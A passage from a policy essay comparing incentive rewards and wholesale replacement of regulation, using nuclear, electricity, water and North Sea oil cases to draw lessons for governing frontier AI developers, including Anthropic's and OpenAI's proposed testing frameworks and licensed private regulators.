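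Rewarding complete reporting would be better. An auditor could take a random sample of a developer's internal alerts, identify those the law required the developer to report, and check whether it had. The developer would earn the payment if it had reported nearly all of them, however many there were. A payment for each report would be worse because it would encourage trivial reports. Like reporting deadlines, the audit would depend on a minimum level of monitoring.

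American aviation rewards pilots for reporting their own mistakes, at almost no cost to the public. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The waiver excludes crimes and accidents. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine for an honest mistake that a developer reported promptly, while leaving the developer liable for any harm.

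### Rewards that make harm cheaper

Protection from liability for the harm itself, such as California's wildfire certificate, is riskier than a waiver for reporting because it reduces what the company pays for harm. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, studied this problem under the Price-Anderson Act, which then required nuclear plants to have about $660 million of cover for damage outside the plant. Part of this was private insurance, and part came from assessments that reactor owners would owe after an accident. They found that higher assessments give owners more reason to install safety systems. A reward that reduces a company's share of the damage should have the opposite effect.

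Suppose an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $40 million a year. A safeguard that costs $15 million a year would halve the chance. If the developer is fully liable, the safeguard saves it $20 million a year in expected liability, so it is worth buying. If a certificate halves the developer's liability, the safeguard saves it only $10 million, which is less than it costs. Expected harm then stays $20 million a year higher than it would be with the safeguard.

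This loss doesn't occur if the certificate requires the safeguard. It can occur with precautions the certifier hasn't thought of, and there could be many of those in a new field. A certifier that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to require few safeguards.

A government could avoid the problem by paying the reward as a fixed sum. In the example, the certificate is worth $20 million a year to the developer before it considers the safeguard. If the government paid it that amount in cash and left its liability intact, the developer would be as well off and would still buy the safeguard. Taxpayers would bear the cost instead of victims, which is arguably fairer but harder to get through a legislature. A cheaper compromise is to protect developers only from liability above a large threshold, so that they keep their full incentive to prevent smaller harms.

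Discounts on fines create a similar problem, but it is simpler to solve. If a developer that signs the EU's code of practice gets a third off a €300 million fine, it has less reason to obey the law than it would without the discount. The European Commission could instead fine a signatory €300 million and a company that hasn't signed €450 million for the same breach. Signing would still save a company a third, but nobody would face a smaller fine than before. The AI Act limits fines to 3% of turnover, so this would work only for a company with a turnover of at least €15 billion. The Commission would also have to be careful not to punish companies for declining a voluntary code.

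### When one authority pays and another regulates

An incentive can also undermine a rule that a different authority enforces. Martin, Baker and Olson counted 21 state incentive programmes that covered 60 nuclear reactors in 16 states. Eleven of the programmes used a fixed formula to reward or penalise a plant for its performance, often measured by its capacity factor. The states wanted cheap electricity, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that the incentives might lead a utility to keep running a reactor that should be shut down for repairs.

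*Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* (Chilk, 1990) records that all the NRC commissioners agreed to publish a draft policy for comment, although the chairman thought it unnecessary at the time. The NRC received 37 comments. Most of the state commissions that replied said that sensible programmes didn't affect safety, while many of the utilities wanted the NRC to discourage incentive programmes. Both groups had a stake in the policy, because the states had designed the programmes and the utilities stood to pay the penalties. The NRC published its final policy in July 1991.

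The policy, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, left the states free to pay for output but objected to several features of their programmes, including the sharp threshold. Suppose a state charges a utility $10 million if a reactor's capacity factor for the year is below 60%. In late December the reactor is at 60.1%, and its engineers want to shut it down for a day to repair a valve. Losing a day would lower the figure by about 0.27 percentage points, to 59.8%, so the repair would cost the utility an extra $10 million. If the state charged $1 million per percentage point instead, the lost day would cost at most about $270,000.

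The NRC recommended a fairly wide deadband, a range of results that bring neither reward nor penalty. New York's commission told the NRC that it already had a deadband for results close to the industry average and used a sliding scale outside that range. The sliding scale matters as much as the deadband, because a $10 million penalty for results just outside the deadband would only move the threshold.

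The NRC also objected to short measurement periods and suggested a rolling average over three or four years. It said long-term measures tend to make safety and economic goals "complementary". Suppose that without the one-day repair, the reactor has a 50% chance of breaking down next year and stopping for ten days. A manager judged on this year's figure loses a day by making the repair. Over three years, the repair prevents an average of five days of stoppage, for a net gain of four days.

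Another objection concerned the NRC's inspection scores, which the agency used to identify problems at reactors and discuss them with the operator. The NRC didn't think the scores were precise enough to determine payments. If a state tied money to a score, the operator might look for a quick way to raise it instead of fixing the underlying fault. AI regulators should be equally careful about tying money to another body's test results.

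As its main remedy, the NRC asked operators to tell it whenever a state was developing or substantially changing an incentive, and to report each reward or penalty they received. Massachusetts had negotiated its plan for the Pilgrim reactor in confidence, as part of a larger settlement with Boston Edison. The NRC accepted that confidential talks might sometimes be necessary but saw little reason for the parties to withhold a plan from it until after adoption. It also thought incentive programmes should give safety the same weight as production.

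There is little evidence that the state programmes did harm. The NRC believed their influence on safety was small, and most utilities told Martin, Baker and Olson that the standards had not noticeably affected how they managed their reactors, though many of the programmes were still fairly new. *An Analysis of the Impacts of Economic Incentive Programs* (Kavanaugh, Monroe and Wood, 1996) examined spending on operations and maintenance from 1986 to 1990, controlling for factors such as a plant's age and size and its owner's finances. Plants in states with a programme spent about $2.3 million a year more than other plants, and those with rewards or penalties based on capacity factor spent about another $1.5 million. Averaged over the whole sample, the effect was $1.32 million, or just over 1% of spending.

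This is mildly reassuring, because companies that were cutting corners would probably have spent less on maintenance. But the study didn't measure safety, and a company that spends more can still delay an urgent shutdown.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied a much stronger incentive to produce. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that earned market prices for their electricity. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that utilities kept. If anything, safety improved at the reactors that were sold, with fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes, and less radiation exposure for workers. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other research that Hausman cites found that output also rose by about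 ten percentage points.

Hausman's explanation is that a safety problem can shut down a reactor, and an idle reactor loses money. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day offline costs its owner $480,000. The owner therefore has a reason to maintain the reactor well, but only if a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety rules or at a plant about to close for good, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. The sales changed who owned the reactors and how they earned money, so the study isn't a direct test of the states' output bonuses.

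An AI developer doesn't necessarily lose sales when one of its models causes an incident, and none of the three state laws requires approval before a release. So if one part of government paid developers to deploy models faster, another would need the power to stop unsafe deployments, and the two would have to coordinate better than California's wildfire and price regulators did.

### Adding rewards to a weak baseline

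All these remedies assume that the existing obligations are worth protecting, but a weak obligation can make safety worse than having none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a base developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for medical advice. The base developer raises the model's safety to a, and the specialist then raises it to b. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, with an equal split, their profits are

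base developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. This looks harmless, because the companies already do slightly better. But the base developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it starts from zero. It therefore stops investing in safety, and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the work for a profit of 0.0049, barely enough to stay in business. These are the results for several rules, assuming that the companies don't renegotiate their split:

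| Minimum for base developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.1900 | 0.0456 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety the most, by 24%. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the base developer earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of model, there is always some weak minimum for the specialist that reduces safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. In another version with three specialists, a minimum reduced safety for two of them.

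Strong legal minimums on both companies double safety and raise each company's profits. The companies don't reach this result on their own because the specialist moves last and would gain by investing less than it promised. A legal minimum lets the base developer rely on the specialist's promise.

Laufer and colleagues don't model rewards, but we can use their formulas to work out what a reward would do here. Suppose the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49 and the government pays it s for each unit of safety above that. If s is below 0.23, the base developer still invests nothing, and the specialist stays at the minimum because going further alone is too expensive. Above 0.23, the specialist would add so much to a safer base model that the base developer gains by investing again, and final safety jumps to about 0.615. A reward of 0.23 is large, almost half of the 0.5 that the specialist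 receives from customers for each unit of safety. If the government paid for every unit instead of only those above the minimum, a reward of 0.2 would cost it 0.098 and leave safety at 0.49.

A minimum of 0.25 for the base developer would restore safety to 0.5 without any payment. Even a small reward to the specialist would then raise safety further. Setting this minimum before adding the incentive is much cheaper, at least in the model.

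The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety perfectly and that every company obeys the rules, and it leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. Its exact numbers therefore mean little, but the weak arrangement it describes could easily arise. The American state laws set no minimum level of safety for base developers. If a health regulator set a modest standard for medical chatbots, a base developer might leave more of the safety work to the companies building the chatbots. Paying those companies a small bonus might not restore the base developer's effort.

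## What happened when other industries replaced their regulation?

When existing obligations are too weak to build on, a government can replace them instead of adding incentives to them. Britain rewrote its safety rules for North Sea oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It has also replaced the regulation of its electricity networks, and in 2025 the government decided to abolish the water regulator for England. Several American states have partly replaced their electricity regulation, and Hawaii gave its main electricity company a new regime in 2021. Service or safety probably improved in Britain's electricity networks and in the North Sea. In every case regulators still had to measure performance, mostly from figures that the companies supplied.

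| | What had gone wrong | What the change removes | Time taken | Known cost | Safety or service afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British electricity networks | Weak incentives to save, then new climate duties | State ownership, then the RPI − X formula | Seven years for the second change | Unexpectedly high profits after both changes | Fewer and shorter power cuts after 1990 |
| Hawaii | A slow shift to renewable power | Frequent rate cases | Three years | Unclear | A fire in 2023 killed 102 people |
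| English water | Pollution, debt and false reports | The regulator, Ofwat | Under way since 2024 | Unknown | Too early to judge |
| North Sea oil | The Piper Alpha explosion | Many detailed safety rules | Seven years | About £1 billion in early safety work | No similar disaster, and fewer serious leaks |

### Britain changed its electricity scheme twice

Britain privatised its regional electricity distributors in 1990 and limited their price rises with the RPI − X formula. The first limits were much too generous. According to Joskow's *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (2014), they let prices rise by an average of 2.5% a year above inflation, or about 13% over five years. The distributors' prices and controllable costs rose at first and fell sharply only after 1995, when later reviews had set tougher limits. By then the original owners had sold the companies to foreign buyers.

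Customers had fewer power cuts and lost fewer minutes of supply, although some people had feared that companies would save money by letting the service get worse. Joskow suggested in 2008 that service probably improved because the British regime included quality standards as well as a price limit. It's hard to tell how much the regime contributed, because privatisation, restructuring and the new price rules all arrived together.

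The company that balances supply and demand on the grid in England and Wales is a clearer test. From 1990 it passed its balancing costs on to customers, and those costs grew from about $75 million a year to almost $400 million in 1993–94. In 1994 the regulator let the company keep a share of any saving against a target and made it bear a share of any overspending. By 1999–2000 the costs had fallen to about $25 million. Privatisation came four years before the incentive, so it doesn't explain the fall very well, although the network was also adapting to many new power stations.

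The same company had no formal incentive to keep the transmission network reliable until 2005. The energy regulator, Ofgem, created one after a blackout in London in 2003. It was equivalent to about £33,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers didn't receive, so an hour-long failure that cut off 100,000 homes, each using one kilowatt, would count as £3.3 million. Ofgem said it had chosen the incentive's strength to get managers' attention and had not tried to estimate what the lost power was worth.

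Ofgem also had to decide how much each network company should invest, which the company knew better than it did. In 2004 it began to offer companies a menu of contracts. Brown and Sappington (2023), in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, explain that a company choosing a higher level of investment received a lower rate of return and kept a smaller share of its savings. Suppose the menu has two options:

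- Option A allows £100 million, pays a £5 million bonus, and gives the company 40% of any saving or overspending.
- Option B allows £120 million, pays no bonus, and gives the company 20% of any saving or overspending.

A company that needs £100 million makes £5 million from option A and £4 million from option B. A company that needs £120 million loses £3 million on option A and breaks even on option B. Each company does best by choosing the option that matches its real needs, so the regulator learns from the choice how much the company needs, which it could not have found out by asking.

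In 2008 Ofgem began a two-year review of RPI − X. Joskow considers the old scheme's record excellent, and it was replaced mostly because the companies' job was changing to include connecting solar panels, electric cars and wind farms. The new scheme, RIIO (revenues = incentives + innovation + outputs), took effect for the distribution companies in 2015. It extended the incentives to environmental results, connection times and social obligations. It also set one allowance for total spending, so that a company had less reason to prefer building things to other ways of solving a problem. Price controls lasted eight years instead of five to encourage companies to plan further ahead.

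Almost all the distribution companies then earned returns well above what Ofgem had expected. They had spent less than their business plans forecast, but apparently not because they had become much more efficient. According to Joskow, policymakers set ambitious goals for things like electric cars, the companies planned to spend accordingly, and progress was slower than anyone had planned for. RIIO included an incentive for accurate business plans, but that doesn't help much when the companies, like the regulator, don't know how much they will need to spend. In the example above, a company that chose option B in good faith and then needed only £100 million would make £4 million from a bad forecast.

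Ofgem returned to a five-year price control in 2023. It also moved some outputs, including good data practices and environmental action plans, from the incentive scheme to the conditions of the companies' licences. Companies now had to deliver these as baseline obligations, without a reward.

The latest controls for electricity transmission and gas networks run from April 2026 to March 2031. Ashurst's *RIIO-3* puts the approved upfront funding at £28.1 billion. Ofgem says its scrutiny produced potential savings of more than £4.5 billion on the £33 billion the companies proposed. That may overstate what customers gained, because a company that needs £90 million and expects a 10% cut can ask for £100 million. Nobody outside the companies can see how much they padded their plans.

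Electricity distribution will follow in April 2028. Ofgem's *Framework decision* calls for longer-term network planning and keeps strong performance incentives outside network investment. The companies must submit their business plans in December 2026, and Ofgem (2026) expects to make its final decisions by the end of 2027. Its methodology, published in May 2026, doesn't yet include the size of any rewards or penalties. After almost 40 years of incentive regulation, Britain will rely more on planning for the largest investments, where forecasts had been least accurate.

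### When only cost savings earned money

American states have usually changed their utility regulation one piece at a time. Traditional regulation had accidentally given many companies what was in effect a price cap. Joskow found that about a third of utilities had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one. A company that cut its costs could therefore keep the savings for years. Rate reviews became more common from about 2000, and state commissions turned to multi-year plans partly to reduce their workload. About a dozen states have adopted a comprehensive scheme or are adopting one. Michigan considered multi-year plans but decided against them, so its payments for outages are an addition to traditional regulation.

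Multi-year rate plans seem to save money. *State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities* (Lowry, Makos and colleagues, 2017) compared the productivity of utilities that rarely had rate cases with that of the whole industry, and concluded that the plans could reduce costs by a total of 3% to 10% after ten years. The true effect could be smaller, because utilities also tend to stay out of rate cases when business conditions are good and they don't need higher prices. Those conditions may also have made some of the companies more productive.

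Customers can lose part of this gain if the company saves money by providing worse service. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka tested this in a 2010 study, summarised by Brown and Sappington, using American data from 1993 to 1999. They found that customers of utilities under incentive regulation had longer power cuts, except where the plan included explicit financial penalties for poor service.

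We'd expect this result from a company that keeps its savings. Suppose a utility can save $2 million a year by employing fewer repair crews, which would add ten minutes to the average customer's time without power. Under a plan that rewards only lower costs, it gains the full $2 million. If the plan also charges $300,000 for each extra minute, cutting the crews would bring $3 million in penalties, more than the company would save, so it keeps them. States weren't assigned their plans at random, though, so those that wrote quality penalties may also have watched their utilities more closely in other ways.

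Such penalties can be large. Massachusetts charged one electricity company about $13.7 million for missing some of its targets, roughly a sixth of the $80 million net income assumed in its rate case. California, where Edison falsified its injury records, now sets service standards for electricity companies without attaching rewards or penalties.

Maine's experience suggests that even a plan with quality incentives can disappoint. The state regulated Central Maine Power under multi-year plans from the mid-1990s until 2013. The plans limited price growth, included incentives for service quality and energy efficiency, and gave the company unusual freedom to make special deals with large customers. Lowry and colleagues think these deals benefited all customers, because large customers who stayed on the network kept contributing to its fixed costs. The state commission was less satisfied with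 the company's performance and went back to traditional regulation in 2014. In 2023 it approved a new plan that lasts only two years, fixes the revenue increases in advance and puts more emphasis on service quality. Maine could return to traditional regulation because it had kept its procedures for rate cases, which a regulator needs under either system.

In a 2014 study, Joskow concludes that incentive regulation takes about as much information as the cost-of-service regulation it replaced, though he thinks regulators use the information better.

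### Hawaii's plan and the fire in Lahaina

Hawaii has promised to produce all its electricity from renewable sources by 2045, and in 2022 it produced 31.8% that way. A utility that profits mainly from its own building projects has little reason to connect its customers' solar panels quickly, so the legislature ordered a new regime for Hawaiian Electric in 2018. The state commission adopted a plan in December 2020, and it took effect in June 2021. The plan sets revenue for five years with a formula based on inflation and productivity, and shares unusually high or low profits with customers. According to Brown and Sappington, it also rewards the utility for connecting new local energy systems faster, getting more low-income customers into efficiency programmes and reducing demand at peak hours.

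Joskow finds the plan promising but thinks it will be hard to run because it has so many components. The commission has a permanent staff of only 68, so its analysis was much less extensive than Ofgem's.

None of the plan's payments depended on preventing wildfires. On 8 August 2023, a fire destroyed much of the town of Lahaina on Maui and killed 102 people. The Maui Fire Department and federal investigators later concluded that a broken Hawaiian Electric power line had started a fire that morning when current returned to it, and that this fire flared up in the afternoon after firefighters had left. The company agreed to pay about half of a $4 billion settlement.

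The new regime probably didn't cause the fire. Old poles and dry grass were already a danger before 2021, and the traditional regime hadn't paid for wildfire safety either. But the plan directed managers' attention to the results the state had chosen, and wildfire safety wasn't among them. Hawaii also penalised the company for long or frequent power cuts. Such a penalty discourages a company from switching off lines in dangerous wind unless the rules exclude precautionary shutdowns.

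Price limits can also delay spending on safety. In June 2022 Hawaiian Electric asked the commission for permission to spend about $190 million on strengthening its network, including work to prevent wildfires. The five-year revenue formula didn't cover a project of that size, so the project needed separate approval. The request was still pending when Lahaina burned, and the commission approved it in early 2024.

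Most of the changes since then have been outside the incentive plan. The company began a programme of precautionary shutdowns in July 2024 and expanded its inspections and equipment upgrades. In 2025 the legislature made it possible to limit the company's liability for future wildfires. Such a limit has the same drawback as California's.

A payment based on wildfire damage would have been of little use anyway, because bankruptcy limits what a utility can lose. Brown and Sappington note that regulators therefore often order specific safety investments and let the utility recover the cost. This approach requires someone to recognise the danger before the disaster, whether or not the regulation includes incentives.

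### Southern Water's missing samples

England privatised its regional water companies in 1989. Ofwat controls their prices, and the Environment Agency enforces the pollution laws. Ofwat gradually built performance payments into its five-yearly price reviews, so a company's revenue would rise or fall with things like leaks, interruptions and the condition of its sewage works. These payments were part of the main price rules from the start, unlike the reward that California added for Edison's injury record.

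Southern Water found a way around one of these measures. Sewage works have to meet limits on what they discharge, and companies had taken over much of the sampling from the Environment Agency. Ofwat found that between 2010 and 2017 Southern's staff had sometimes used tankers to move sewage away from a works before a sample was due. This left no outflow to test, so the works avoided a failed sample.

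Suppose a works breaks its limits on 10% of days and an inspector takes twelve samples a year on random days. The chance that at least one sample fails is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If staff can stop the flow whenever they expect a bad result, that chance falls almost to zero. The remaining samples are all genuine, so an auditor who checked the laboratory's results would find nothing wrong.

In 2019 Ofwat fined Southern £3 million and made it return about £123 million to customers through lower bills, partly to make up for performance penalties it had avoided and partly in place of a larger fine. A criminal court fined the company another £90 million in 2021, after the Environment Agency prosecuted it for thousands of illegal sewage discharges. The two cases covered overlapping years but concerned different laws. Because pollution law had remained in force alongside the performance payments,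 the state could punish the pollution as well as the false reports.

Public anger at the industry kept growing, mainly over sewage in rivers, companies' debts and rising bills. In October 2024 the British government set up a commission under Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Its final report in July 2025 made 88 recommendations. The best known was to replace Ofwat with a single new regulator, which would also take over the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water duties of the Environment Agency and Natural England, the state's nature adviser.

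Cunliffe's commission thought Ofwat had relied too much on statistical comparisons between companies and had not known enough about the condition of each company's pipes and treatment works. It wanted supervisors who understood individual companies and could step in early. Such supervisors could catch problems that standard metrics miss, but regulation would depend more on their judgement, and a company could pressure them in private.

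The government accepted the main recommendation on the day the report came out and published a white paper with more detail in January 2026. Abolishing Ofwat requires an Act of Parliament, and the price controls that Ofwat set in December 2024 run until 2030. Ofwat's performance payments will therefore probably continue for several years after the decision to abolish it.

The new regime's results are not yet known, but pollution was getting worse when the government decided to change the regulation. The Environment Agency counted 75 serious pollution incidents by water companies in England in 2024, up from 47 in 2023. More inspections may account for part of the rise.

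The biggest recent improvement in measurement happened without a new regime. In 2010 only about 7% of England's storm overflows, the outlets that release untreated sewage after heavy rain, had a monitor recording when they were in use. By the end of 2023 they all did. The monitors helped cause the outcry by showing people for the first time how often sewage entered their local river. The companies run the monitors, but an automatic record is harder to avoid than a sample taken on a known date. Cunliffe's commission recommended more automated monitoring, with checks by outsiders.

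### Safety cases in the North Sea

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this, so when the other pump failed, they started the first one. Gas escaped around the plate and exploded. The night shift should have learned from the platform's written permits that the valve was missing, but staff did not use the permit system properly.

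The Department of Energy was responsible for both platform safety and promoting oil production. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the disaster and missed the faults in the permit system. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections superficial. He also thought detailed rules had encouraged companies to focus on compliance instead of looking for dangers on their own platforms. A rule can require a certain number of fire pumps, for example, but the people who wrote it can't know how a fire would spread on every platform.

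Cullen published his report in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of its recommendations. In 1991 it moved responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting production. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to write a safety case. This document identifies the ways a major accident could happen and argues, with evidence, that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. From November 1995 no platform could operate without a case that the regulator had accepted. The government replaced many of the detailed rules with broader duties over the same period.

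"Reasonably practicable" means that an operator must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose a platform has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that kills 50 people, and a new wall would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the wall would prevent 0.5 deaths on average. If the operator values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. If "grossly" means more than five times the benefit, the operator must build the wall if it costs less than £5 million. But if its engineers estimate the original chance at 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to £500,000. No one can check either estimate against the platform's record, because at either rate most platforms would never have such a fire.

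The industry spent about £1 billion on early improvements, according to a later account by its trade association. Some of these came from an ordinary detailed rule that the government introduced in 1989, long before the first safety case. It required emergency valves on pipelines connected to platforms, because gas from pipelines had fed the Piper Alpha fire. So safety cases didn't cause every change after 1988.

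No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed anywhere near as many people. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If disasters of this size had continued at about the pre-1988 rate of one every 20 years, there would still have been a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of seeing none in the 30 years after 1995.

Oil and gas leaks happen much more often, so they are better evidence. The Health and Safety Executive recorded more than 100 major or significant leaks a year in the late 1990s and 61 in 2008–09. The number rose to 85 the next year and fell to 73 the year after. Leaks before and after Piper Alpha can't be compared, because the regulator only began to collect these figures systematically in late 1992, after Cullen recommended a database. Lower production could also explain part of the later fall, as the fields were running down.

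A platform can be in poor condition even when the regulator has accepted its safety case. Two men died in a gas leak on Shell's Brent Bravo platform in 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained the equipment meant to prevent major accidents. The inspectors compared the equipment with what companies had promised in their safety cases, which the regulator could not have done by reading the documents more carefully.

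### Did replacement solve the measurement problem?

Replacing the regulation mostly gave regulators a different problem. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used to argue with companies about what they had spent and now argues more about what they will need to spend. Hawaii measured the progress of its energy policy quite carefully but left out the danger that turned out to matter most. In the North Sea, an inspector under the old rules could count fire pumps, but the regulator now has to judge an operator's estimate of a very small risk. The new question is much closer to what the public cares about but harder to answer.

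Unlike a list of metrics, a safety case requires the company to look for dangers its regulator hasn't thought of. Southern Water had no reason to do that for its sewage works, since its payments depended only on the results Ofwat had chosen. But a company that writes its own safety argument can leave out dangers it would prefer not to find, so the North Sea regime needs inspectors who can visit the platform and stop production.

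An AI developer's laboratory is harder to inspect than an oil platform. North Sea inspectors can test a valve, and they know from long experience which kinds of leak lead to explosions. Experts do not agree in the same way on which faults in an AI model would lead to a catastrophe. A government that replaced its AI rules would still have to give inspectors access to the models and the records, and it could start doing that under its current rules.

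The other difficulty is that replacing regulation takes years. British oil platforms took more than seven years after Piper Alpha to complete the change, and Ofgem took about as long to move its distributors to RIIO. Oil platforms and power lines last for decades, so the new rules still applied to much of the equipment that had prompted them. ChatGPT, by contrast, was released in late 2022, less than seven years ago.

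## What would replacing the regulation of AI developers involve?

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI lets a government stop the release of a dangerous model. A reward can't stop a release either, because the developer can turn the money down. Some proposals for replacing the present regulation would create a power to stop releases, but others would not, and several would only add duties to the existing ones. The European Union already has a limited version of this power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, but providers don't need its approval before a release.

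### Utility regulation and public ownership

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and large models. They would apply remedies from the laws governing railways, telephones and electricity. For example, a government could make a company serve all its customers on equal terms, or stop a cloud provider from owning products that compete with its customers'. Under full utility regulation, a public commission would also set prices.

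Price control would make incentive add-ons much easier to pay for, because a commission that set a developer's revenue could add a bonus to it. The usual American cap on such incentives is 1% to 3% of revenue. That would allow $470 million to $1.4 billion for a company with yearly revenue of $47 billion, about Anthropic's rate in May 2026.

Frontier developers, unlike electricity distributors, already compete for customers, so there is less reason to control their prices. Traditional utility pricing could also make AI more dangerous. It rewards companies for building, which may lead a utility to build substations it doesn't need, but might lead an AI developer to build more data centres and train larger models sooner. Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies mostly avoid this problem, because regulators can require equal terms and separate ownership without controlling prices.

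Utility regulation wouldn't remove any of the developers' existing safety duties, but it also wouldn't by itself stop a dangerous release. Many states make a utility obtain a certificate before it builds a power plant. A legislature could require a similar certificate for AI models, but it could do that without regulating prices.

Public ownership could mean a government laboratory that works alongside private ones. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), want the American government to build its own AI capacity so that it depends less on a few contractors. Such a laboratory would leave private developers and their duties as they are. If the government instead took over the developers, it could stop a release by deciding against it, but it would be judging its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, promoting nuclear power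 and regulating its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

Supporters of public ownership can point to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government owns but which still needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its reactors. An independent regulator would help with AI too. But a government that saw AI as a race with China would have reasons to hurry, and a regulator might find it harder to overrule than a private company.

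### Government testing before release

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal law that Khan compares to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until that agency has certified the design. What Anthropic (2026) proposes is looser:

1. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
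2. It publishes the results when it releases a substantially more capable model, and reports on its overall risks at least every six months.
3. An outside evaluator sees the full report and the developer's most capable models, and publishes its own assessment.
4. A government agency checks that the reports and the evaluation were done properly, and whether they found a significant risk of catastrophe.
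5. If there is a violation, the agency can seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects it, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic firmly recommends the first three steps but presents the last two as options for legislators to consider. Even with all five, developers would not need the agency's approval for each model, so its power would be closer to ordering a product recall than to certifying an aircraft. Developers would have to engage an evaluator "regularly", but not necessarily before every release, so customers could be using a dangerous model before any outsider had examined it.

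A government could abuse this power to punish a company it disliked or to help a rival. Anthropic suggests safeguards against this, such as requiring the agency to ask a court for each remedy, hold equally capable models to the same standard, and act only on specific, listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. The last requirement would restrict the agency even when its experts saw a danger that the evaluator had missed. To act, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time and access to do the job.

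Aviation also shows why it matters who does the testing. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Anthropic would let a government agency rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. This would keep evaluators from depending on the developers they judge. Anthropic also suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

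OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) announced a plan with a much weaker test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already runs voluntary evaluations of models, would have to examine the most capable ones before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight could be released without a completed evaluation, however dangerous they were.

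OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for their releases and that several sources of expertise are better than one official gatekeeper. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But she objects that publishing a warning doesn't prevent a release, and that holding a developer liable after a catastrophe doesn't undo the harm. She suggests that a missed deadline could instead lead to a limited extension. She thinks CAISI would probably find it harder to hire experts whom AI companies also want than to pay for computing, because running tests is cheap compared with training a model.

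### Licensed private regulators

A government can also set the goal and leave the methods to private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license these regulators and require companies to buy regulation from one of them. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. Under their plan, a government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI. A private regulator would then write detailed rules, monitor the banks, perhaps with AI tools that sample transactions, and penalise violations. The government would check whether the regulator's clients met the target.

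Hadfield and Clark think this would fix two faults in current regulation. Legislators can't turn their aims into technical rules fast enough, and when they leave the rules to industry bodies, unelected people decide how much risk or discrimination to accept. In a regulatory market, public officials would make those decisions, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to carry them out. The same regulator could also work in many countries and adapt its service to each government's targets.

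The proposal goes further than the independent verification organisations in California and Connecticut, which certify companies that volunteer. A private regulator's rules could replace the safety framework that each developer now writes for itself. The regulator could also stop a dangerous release if its licence gave it that power.

Companies would prefer a lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the regulators against the outcomes it has set. This should work for bank fraud, which happens every day, but AI catastrophes would be rare enough that a lenient regulator's clients would usually have the same clean record as a strict one's. Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will suit every circumstance.

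### Why a bounty for catching unsafe companies can fail

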